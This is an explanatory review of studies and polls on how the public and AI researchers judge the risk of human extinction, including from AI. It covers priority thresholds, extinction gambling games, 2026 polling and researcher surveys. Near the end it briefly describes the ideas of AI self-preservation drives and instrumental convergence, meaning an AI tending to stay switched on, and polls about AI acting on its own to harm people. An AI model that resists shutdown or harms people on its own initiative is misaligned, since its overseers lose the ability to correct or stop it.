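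In another experiment, with 568 Americans, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value by multiplying the likelihood of an event by the size of its consequences. The examples included an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of unprepared people. Most understood the lesson, since 85% solved at least two of the three practice problems. The researchers then told the group to apply the method to extinction.

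The training barely changed the threshold or the priority ratings, but it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. This raised the share of people whose threshold was above their own estimate from 61% to 77%, making extinction look less urgent by their own standards.

The untreated group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, although the two experiments used nearly the same rating scale only two months apart. That gap is about twelve times as large as the effect of the question about the city. Everyone in the first experiment had just considered a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it happened, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a difference this large is evidence against Coleman and colleagues' suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, even if these particular arguments failed to change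 them.

The training also didn't cover how much a given amount of money would reduce a danger. A participant who learned the lesson perfectly could still prefer to spend on healthcare, where the benefits are easier to see.

### Is a 30% threshold reasonable?

Many specialists in extinction risk would make preventing extinction the top priority at a probability far below 30%, but on some moral views the public's higher threshold is not a mistake.

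If we count only deaths in a population of today's size, a 5% chance of extinction over a century means 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year. That would add about 6% to the 62 million deaths that already occur each year, so it is not obviously wrong to think that healthcare and poverty deserve more attention. At a 30% chance, the expected toll is 24 million a year, and putting extinction first becomes much more natural. This comparison is rough because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would kill people of every age. The probability at which extinction should take priority is therefore probably somewhat lower than deaths alone imply.

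A 30% threshold is much harder to defend on the total view, where even a small fraction of a percent would be enough to put extinction first. The main way to defend it is to argue that very little can be done to reduce the risk. In the first American survey, 92% said that humanity could take actions that would at least slightly reduce the risk, but that answer is compatible with expecting only a very small reduction.

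Coleman and colleagues point out that expected value is not the only way to make decisions, but the alternatives they mention mostly make the threshold harder to defend. Someone who is averse to risk gives the worst outcomes extra weight, and a strong precautionary principle can give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority over ordinary benefits, so both would lower the threshold. Better defences are that we owe more to people who are suffering now, or that a guess about the next hundred years is too unreliable to reorder a government's budget. A person who knows that their 5% is little more than a guess might sensibly want a wide margin.

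People's answers about the city are more of a problem. The certain loss of a million people equals, in expected deaths, a 0.0125% chance of losing all 8 billion. So anyone counting lives who would make saving the city the highest priority, even if only when its loss was certain, should do the same for preventing extinction once its chance reaches 0.0125%. Among participants who had just answered the question about the city, the median answer for extinction was 9.5%, 760 times as high. Some may have answered 100% for the city because they couldn't answer "never". The others can't defend both answers by counting lives, whether or not they count future generations.

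The first American survey contains an even plainer contradiction. 63% of participants agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but 71% said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was before reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. At least 34% must therefore have said both. The simplest explanation is that it is easy to agree with a statement about a grave danger when the question mentions no other issue. That is a reason to be careful with any poll or open letter that asks people only whether they agree.

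### Games in which players can go extinct

Participants in these studies lose nothing by answering carelessly, so some psychologists have designed games in which players can lose their own money.

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment with 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction". A player who goes extinct loses the entire bonus earned so far and can't earn any more. Players can spend some of their earnings on safety, and every 2p halves the risk for that round.

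The researchers found the best policy by dynamic programming, which starts from the last round and works backwards. A single round shows roughly how it works. Suppose a player has £2 at stake, counting the bonus so far and what they can still expect to earn, and each 2p spent halves the risk. If the risk is 10%, the first halving cuts it by five percentage points, which is worth 10p. The second is worth 5p and the third 2.5p. The fourth is worth only 1.25p, less than the 2p it costs, so the player should pay for three.

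| Risk in the round | Worthwhile halvings with £2 at stake | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 | 2p | 1.25% |
| 5% | 2 | 4p | 1.25% |
| 10% | 3 | 6p | 1.25% |

In this example, a good player reduces every risk to the same level, however large it was at first. If the stake doubled to £4, it would be worth buying one more halving in each row.

Real players spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly from round to round, and they went extinct more often than they would have under the best policy.

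Players did better in a related game. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024), 157 people chose 100 times between two lotteries. The safe one paid 1p half the time, and the risky one paid 10p 47.5% of the time but had a 5% chance of extinction. The risky lottery paid 4.25p more on average, so the 5% risk was worth taking only while the player had less than about 85p to lose.

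In one version, extinction stopped the player from earning more but left the money already won. The earnings still to come shrink as the game goes on, so the best plan is to play safe for 56 rounds and then gamble until the end. In the other version, extinction also wiped out the money already won, so the best plan is to gamble more at the start, when the player has little to lose, and become more careful as the winnings build up.

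Players roughly followed both patterns, even though calculating the second exactly takes a computer. When extinction ended only future earnings, they were too cautious, and 23% survived to the end, compared with 10% under the best plan. When they could lose everything, 57% survived, compared with 67% under the best plan, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A later paper, *Decision making under extinction risk*, reports three experiments with the same kind of task. Again the players' general strategies were fairly good, but they took risks to win back losses, responded too little to the amount at stake, and neglected the earnings that extinction would prevent. The last mistake resembles one in Schubert, Caviola and Faber's study, where some people overlooked the human future until a sentence reminded them of it.

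These games can't show how much people care about humanity, because the stakes are small, the screen displays the odds, and the future a player loses is their own. The games do suggest that people can take account of a lost future reasonably well when it is theirs and the rules are clear. So when people give low priority to preventing human extinction, the reason probably isn't a simple inability to think about irreversible loss.

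### What moves people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

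Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, which makes it better than asking them to rate each message separately, but it can only produce a relative order. The results could look the same whether all 18 messages would have led thousands of people to write to their representatives or none would have led anyone to. With only three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can also substantially lower the theme's average, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health.

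Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, conclude that campaigns should lead with jobs and children. They think messages about extinction do badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. The message test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Avoiding reminders of death can't fully explain the result, since messages about weapons of mass destruction are also reminders of death and did better. A compelling message also doesn't necessarily lead to action. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

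In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who had chosen to attend and who completed a survey both before and after the event.

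The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 gave a higher one afterwards and only 6 gave a lower one. People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most, with nine of the 15 raising theirs and none lowering it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their answer and none raised it.

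The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no control group. Some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher figure after hearing a speaker argue for it, although the survey was anonymous. So the result shows only that estimates can rise after a receptive audience hears an hour of argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal attempt to test arguments for AI risk on the American public, and its author found the results very confusing.

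The Harvard survey also included a question on whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Agreement was 93% before the talk and 96% after it, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Agreement started so high that it had little room to rise. The survey had no questions about what people would give up for this priority or whether they intended to act on it.

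Critics such as Richards and colleagues worry instead that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

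Headlines about catastrophe slightly strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people considered more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such effect.

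This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people stop worrying about another. It is weaker evidence against the critics, because participants could rate both dangers as high as they liked. A minister with one afternoon for AI policy or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Extinction fell to sixth place when Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked for a ranking, which shows how much difference a forced choice can make. If anything, everyday problems drew attention away from extinction in that case.

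### From ranking to acting

Schubert, Caviola and Faber also recruited 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The participants came from a newsletter for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and from social media groups about existential risk. Of the 28 who read the basic version of Parfit's question and gave the expected ranking, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad, compared with about a fifth of the public.

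Schubert and colleagues think that judging extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for devoting oneself to preventing it. Joining the movement may also lead people to that judgement, since Parfit's argument is well known among people concerned about existential risk, and many participants had probably met it after joining. Either way, people who make preventing extinction their cause seem to differ from others in judging it uniquely bad. Large majorities of both groups call it the worst outcome, so that view doesn't distinguish them.

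People's beliefs about who can reduce the risk also matter. The 251 Americans who ranked the eight issues also rated from 1 to 7 how much different actors could meaningfully reduce extinction risk. Governments averaged 5.8 and companies 4.9, but typical citizens only 3.0. Someone with those beliefs can be sincerely worried about extinction and want the government to spend much more on preventing it, yet see no reason to change their own behavior.

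People who want to reduce existential risk may still spend money on it badly. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers, any of which could destroy humanity. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the chances of survival multiply. Suppose there were just two dangers, with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the first from 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 9% × 40% = 3.6%. Raising the second from 40% to 80% looks like a far bigger improvement, but gives 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

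Participants rightly gave more to dangers that money could reduce more easily. But as in the investment game, they responded too little to differences between risks, spreading the money too evenly and giving too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. They did this even when the researchers had stated the odds and the goal, so someone who neglects the gravest danger may still believe in it.

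Most of the people in these experiments had no company or career in AI to protect, yet they tended to call extinction the worst outcome, say that society should do much more about it, and still put healthcare first. So holding these views together doesn't prove that an AI researcher is insincere, unless much of the public is insincere too. The head of an AI company who has thought about extinction for years and considers it uniquely bad has a weaker excuse, because they can't claim to have overlooked the future or to be unable to affect it.

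## Surveys of the public: concern, priority and votes

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026. When Gallup asked Americans that month to name the country's most important problem, only 1% gave an answer about computers or technology. If both samples represent the country, well over 90% of those who were very concerned about AI's threat to human survival would have named something else.

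Both figures are probably accurate, because the two questions measure different things. A campaigner could cite the first figure to argue that the public is frightened of AI, and a lobbyist could cite the second to argue that hardly anyone cares.

### Why 73% and 1% can both be right

Quinnipiac's question mentioned the issue, while Gallup's asks people to name a problem themselves, so Gallup's answers measure salience. The obvious explanation for the gap is that people worry about AI when someone brings it up and otherwise forget about it.

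That can't be the whole explanation, because AI does just as badly when it is on a list. For its *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), the polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16 that included AI. Only 1% chose AI, and another 3% put it second. The figures for the same question were 1% and 2% in Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026).

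A much larger share of people choose AI when they can pick several issues. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,119 adults in October which issues were among the most important for their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% included AI, compared with 85% for the economy. The shares for the five issues in the article add up to 337%, so the average person included more than three of them.

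| Question | Did it mention AI? | Answers allowed | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? (September) | Yes | AI is the only subject | 73% |
| Which issues are among the most important for your vote? (October) | Yes | Several | 35% |
| Which is the biggest issue facing the country? (June) | Yes | One | 1% |
| What is the country's most important problem? (September) | No | Usually one | 1% |

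The share seems to fall mainly because people have to choose, and much less because nobody has reminded them of AI. The comparison is rough because the polls used different samples and Echelon Insights asked its question before AI risk became headline news in September.

Other issues also lose most of their support when people have to choose. The next table compares AP-NORC's October figures with Gallup's for September.

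| Issue | Among the most important for their vote | Named as the most important problem |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 85% | 31% (all economic problems) |
| Cost of living | 84% | 13% |
| Healthcare | 69% | 3% |
| War with Iran | 64% | 7% (war in the Middle East) |
| AI | 35% | 1% (computers and technology) |

Healthcare falls from 69% to 3%, a 23-fold drop. AI's drop from 35% to 1% looks steeper, but Gallup rounds its figures, so the 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. At 1.5%, AI's drop would also be about 23-fold. Gallup's 3% doesn't mean that Americans don't care about healthcare. The environment, crime and terrorism scored 1% in September, the same as AI.

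Gallup's category is also imprecise. Gallup might count someone who fears losing their job to AI under unemployment, which also scored 1%, and people who complain about technology may mean social media. The share who name human extinction from AI unprompted is probably well below 1%.

### What "concerned" means

People can be concerned about a risk they think is unlikely. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems could "potentially" threaten human survival, and a person who puts the chance at 2% can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned. The same person might want a far higher probability before putting the problem first. Among Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey, the median probability required for that was 30%.

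In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities studied why members of the American public rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Of those who disagreed, 36% put other priorities first. A poll that reports only agreement and disagreement would group them with people who think the danger is imaginary.

The questions also refer to different times. Gallup asks about problems facing the country today, and Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in ten years can be very concerned about it and still name inflation as today's biggest problem. Blue Rose Research (2026), which polled 6,594 people in March, likewise found that voters were concerned about losing jobs to AI even if they didn't see an immediate threat.

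When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The difference matters for policy because someone who mainly fears terrorists with AI may want strict controls on who can use it but not object to more capable models for trusted users.

Another September poll is harder to reconcile with Gallup's 1%. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The share who answered "almost certain" was at least ten times the share who mentioned technology to Gallup, although a person who really thought this would have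 a strong reason to call AI the country's most important problem, even if the disaster were decades away.

Some of the 17% may have meant only that AI would almost certainly be capable of destroying humanity. Others may have picked the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI, or clicked through the online survey without much thought. So it would be a mistake to treat the 17% as people with a p(doom) above 90%.

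### Did the September warnings change anything?

The timing of the polls may explain a little of the gap. Quinnipiac interviewed people at the end of September, after news of Coxon's resignation and the other warnings had spread. Gallup dates its poll 1 September. In the previous five years, its September polls began between the 1st and the 3rd and ended between the 15th and the 23rd, so it probably did some of its 2026 interviews before the warnings had spread.

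But technology scored only 1% in Gallup's monthly figures for April and August, and below half a per cent in every other month from March to September. Gallup's table ends in September, so it can't show whether the warnings later raised the figure. Even if they tripled it, AI would only have matched healthcare.

Other questions suggest that opinion was already negative before September. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse, little changed from its March poll. Blue Rose Research found in March that 57% thought AI was moving too fast. When AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question after the warnings, 64% said it was too fast, a quarter were satisfied with the pace and 8% wanted it faster (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The seven-point difference could be a real rise or could come from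 the change of pollster. Blue Rose Research recorded 15% as unsure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers covered all but a few per cent of respondents.

### AI in the midterm elections

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) covered about 80,000 voters across all 50 states in the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026. About 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including immigration and healthcare, so AI was probably the top issue for very few voters.

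Polls before the election had similar results. In a Gallup survey, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 wanted the same for ending the war (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

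Data centres were the part of the AI industry that did matter to many voters. Quinnipiac found that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. In Gallup's October survey of registered voters, 30% rated the construction of data centres as extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities of voters opposed data centres in their community.

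Opposition to data centres is poor evidence of concern about extinction, because people can oppose a large building nearby for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as noise or electricity bills. But it fits the finding that beliefs affect behaviour more reliably when it takes few steps of reasoning to get from one to the other. A resident who dislikes a proposed data centre knows what to oppose and which officials to complain to, which is less obvious for someone who fears extinction.

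Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 35% of respondents counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. The samples differ, but many people who would like a candidate to be strict about AI apparently don't consider it one of their main reasons for choosing one.

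Many people also weren't sure which party a worried voter should support. Two polls on this question at the end of September had very different results.

| Better party on AI | Quinnipiac, registered voters | AP-NORC, all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 42% | 23% |
| Republicans | 29% | 21% |
| Neither, or no difference | 13% | 39% |

In Quinnipiac's poll, people who saw no difference between the parties had to volunteer that answer. Far more people in AP-NORC's poll said they trusted neither party to do a good job, probably because the question made that answer easier to give. The Democrats' lead was 13 points in Quinnipiac's poll and two in AP-NORC's. Much of the apparent preference for one party on AI therefore seems to be a general party preference that people express when a question gives them little alternative.

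Votes are a weak test of whether people mean what they tell pollsters about extinction, because a vote is a choice between two packages of policies. Someone who thinks both parties would handle AI equally badly loses nothing on AI by voting based on the cost of living. An election between two candidates who agreed on the economy but disagreed about AI would be a clearer test, but such elections are rare.

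### Slowing down or stopping

Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 47% chose slowing down, the most popular option, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

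Other polls have found much more support for a halt. In the *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), run by the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. In Politico's poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits.

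| Poll | What people were judging | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing or continuing | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping, slowing down or two other options | 30% |

The apparent halving of support for a halt probably arose because many people want AI companies to be more careful and will choose whichever cautious option a poll offers them. A real fall that large would be odd in the year when worries about AI became front-page news. The Future of Life Institute's own figures support this explanation. Nearly three-quarters of its sample backed slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of the sample must have backed both that and an immediate pause, although the two are compatible only if the slow development comes after the pause.

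The safest reading is that a large majority wants AI to develop more slowly and that perhaps three in ten people prefer a halt even when they could choose a slowdown. The halt in Quinnipiac's question would last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, so the question doesn't show how many people would want a permanent ban.

Support for regulation is even broader. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Only 9% opposed the standards.

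Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so for them the slower development mentioned in the question is an extra benefit rather than a sacrifice. The most informative answers come from people who do not think AI is moving too fast, who made up 36% of AP-NORC's poll. If the two polls, taken within days of each other, describe the same public, at least 22% of adults support independent standards without thinking that AI is moving too fast. That is more than half of the 36%, so support for standards extends to people who might regret the delay.

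Neither poll mentioned a sacrifice that respondents would have to make themselves, such as paying more for a service, receiving a smaller pension or waiting longer for a cure for a disease. A person can favour slowing AI and then oppose it once they learn what they would lose. The 86% is good evidence that safety standards would be popular when announced, but much weaker evidence that they would stay popular if they required such sacrifices.

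In AP-NORC's survey, eight in ten people thought that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and the same proportion said this of protecting American workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans also wanted the government to promote innovation. These goals could conflict, but people rated each one separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

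### Do worried people use AI less?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. This national trend does not suggest that people who fear AI avoid it.

This doesn't show that worried people keep using AI, because the new users and the newly worried could be different people. Comparing age groups doesn't settle the matter either. An earlier AP-NORC poll found that young adults led other age groups in adopting AI. In Blue Rose Research's survey, people aged 18 to 34 were also more optimistic about AI's future than people over 65 (47% optimistic and 36% pessimistic, against 41% and 44%). But Quinnipiac found that Gen Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs.

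Even a perfect survey of people's worry about AI and their use of it would show little about whether the worry is sincere. One person giving up a chatbot has practically no effect on whether AI causes extinction, and that person may fall behind at work, so even someone very worried could reasonably keep their subscription.

### Politics and trust

Liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry that AI could end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

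Party differences are similar on broader questions. In a September survey reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

Liberals may have followed the news about AI more closely or found the warnings more convincing. Some people may also have adopted the view that fits their opinion of President Trump, who has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk. Saad also found that Democrats rated most midterm issues as more important than Republicans did, which suggests that some of the difference reflects how people feel about the country when the other party is in power. To the extent that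 either partisan explanation is true, a rise in stated concern is weaker evidence of what people expect AI to do.

The division is still modest compared with many in American politics. In Politico's poll, 60% of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. Support for a pause was 44% among Trump voters and 58% among Harris voters. So in both groups, more than a tenth of people saw at least a moderate risk but did not choose a pause.

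Politico's poll also asked what people thought of AI leaders who warn that their own technology could kill everyone. About half thought the leaders believed the warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. In a Quinnipiac poll ten days later, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Together, the figures imply that at least roughly a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but still think they are sincere about the danger.

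## Surveys of AI researchers: risk estimates and what they recommend

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not yet call for a slowdown.

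Three years earlier, in 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and only 35% preferred slower progress (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Researchers may have changed their minds since, but the 2023 question was about AI progress in general, and wording can make a large difference, as it did in polls of the American public. The same team ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists its results as coming soon. The 2023 survey is still the most useful for comparing researchers' estimates of the risk with what they would do about it.

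### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of the researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. The half of respondents at or below the median can contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged more than 27%. At least a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more.

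Which figure matters depends on the question. The median helps explain why the typical AI researcher carries on as normal, since the typical researcher sees a 95% chance that nothing of the kind will happen. A government that thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which implies more than three times as much risk. Researchers whose estimates are well above the median are the ones whose conduct most needs explaining, and neither figure describes them.

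The answers also varied with the question. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of the first three versions below and asked everyone the fourth.

| What respondents judged | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
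| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, once AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% | 9% |

The share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% on the fourth question to 51% on the one about control.

Losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from losing control can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI overall. But the group who read about losing control gave a higher mean answer, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The fourth question had an even larger effect in the other direction. It covers at least as many bad outcomes as the others, yet the same people's mean answer was much lower, probably because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, most of which were not terrible.

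### What researchers would do about it

Seventy percent of the researchers surveyed thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does. They would give up little by recommending this, since AI researchers would receive some of the money. Grace and colleagues also defined safety research broadly, including work on making algorithms easier to interpret and on how to spread the benefits of AI, so the 70% includes people with no particular interest in extinction.

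Researchers disagreed much more about speed. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress (5% much slower), 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress (16% much faster).

The question told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That rules out the argument that slowing down would let a careless rival pull ahead. The 65% who didn't choose slower progress must have had other reasons, such as doubting that a delay would make AI safer or not wanting to postpone its benefits. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

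These totals imply that at least 16% of researchers saw a serious risk without wanting to slow down, since 51% put at least a 10% chance on a catastrophe from loss of control and 35% wanted slower progress. If we replace the 51% with the 38% from the fourth question, the minimum falls to 3%. The true share could be far higher in both cases, and anyone can check it because Grace and colleagues posted the anonymised responses.

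Campaigners sometimes use the risk estimates to support remedies that few respondents chose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% figure to argue for halting the race through global coordination. The figure is good evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously in 2023, but poor evidence that they wanted a halt, since only one in 20 wanted progress to be much slower.

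Respondents also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. They rated the importance of this problem separately from the value of working on it. Of the respondents, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

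Those answers are consistent. Another year of work on a very hard problem may achieve little. Many respondents may also have thought the problem could wait, since their combined forecast in 2023 gave AI only an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The case for waiting weakens as AI approaches that level.

Fifty-five percent of respondents also said that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. So a researcher can give catastrophe a 5% chance and still think that most people demanding action misunderstand the research.

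### How far to trust the estimates

People who put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% may not mean it literally. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. If a researcher's 5% meant one in a million, the expected deaths from extinction would fall from 400 million to 8,000, and there would be much less inaction to explain. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most graduates, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but it could still be large.

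Readers can also misunderstand what experts were estimating. In a 2025 report on a panel of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute presented one set of answers as the probabilities of different speeds of AI progress. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say each scenario best matched reality. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

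A more common objection is that people who are worried about AI are more likely to answer surveys about its risks. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. But the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, respondents received $50, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of superhuman AI. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, AI Impacts found that the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

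This is strong evidence that a few enthusiasts did not produce the median. The mean is easier to distort. If a tenth of the respondents were deeply worried and all answered 60%, they would contribute six of the mean's 16 percentage points.

Samples recruited without such precautions can give very different results. In a survey of forecasters described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, about twice the share among Grace and colleagues' respondents. Epoch AI characterised the group as mostly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety.

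The 2023 survey underrepresents industry researchers, who were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median, so the imbalance may not have affected the headline result. But industry includes everyone from chip designers to bank analysts, and the people building the most capable models could hold different views.

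### Do researchers know the safety research?

Researchers who want more work on AI safety may know very little about existing work. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 58% had never heard of "scalable oversight" or knew only the name. The term refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, one of the main things a worried researcher might work on. At least a third of the sample must therefore have agreed that researchers should be concerned while knowing, at most, the name of this approach.

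Even more people (63%) were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the abstract that 21% had heard of it, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. Many also didn't know standard terms from their own field, and 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory.

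Field found that opinions formed two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off an AI that misbehaved. People who expected AIs to develop their own drives tended to think that researchers should be concerned. These correlations don't show that experts belong to two separate camps, since people could fall anywhere between them.

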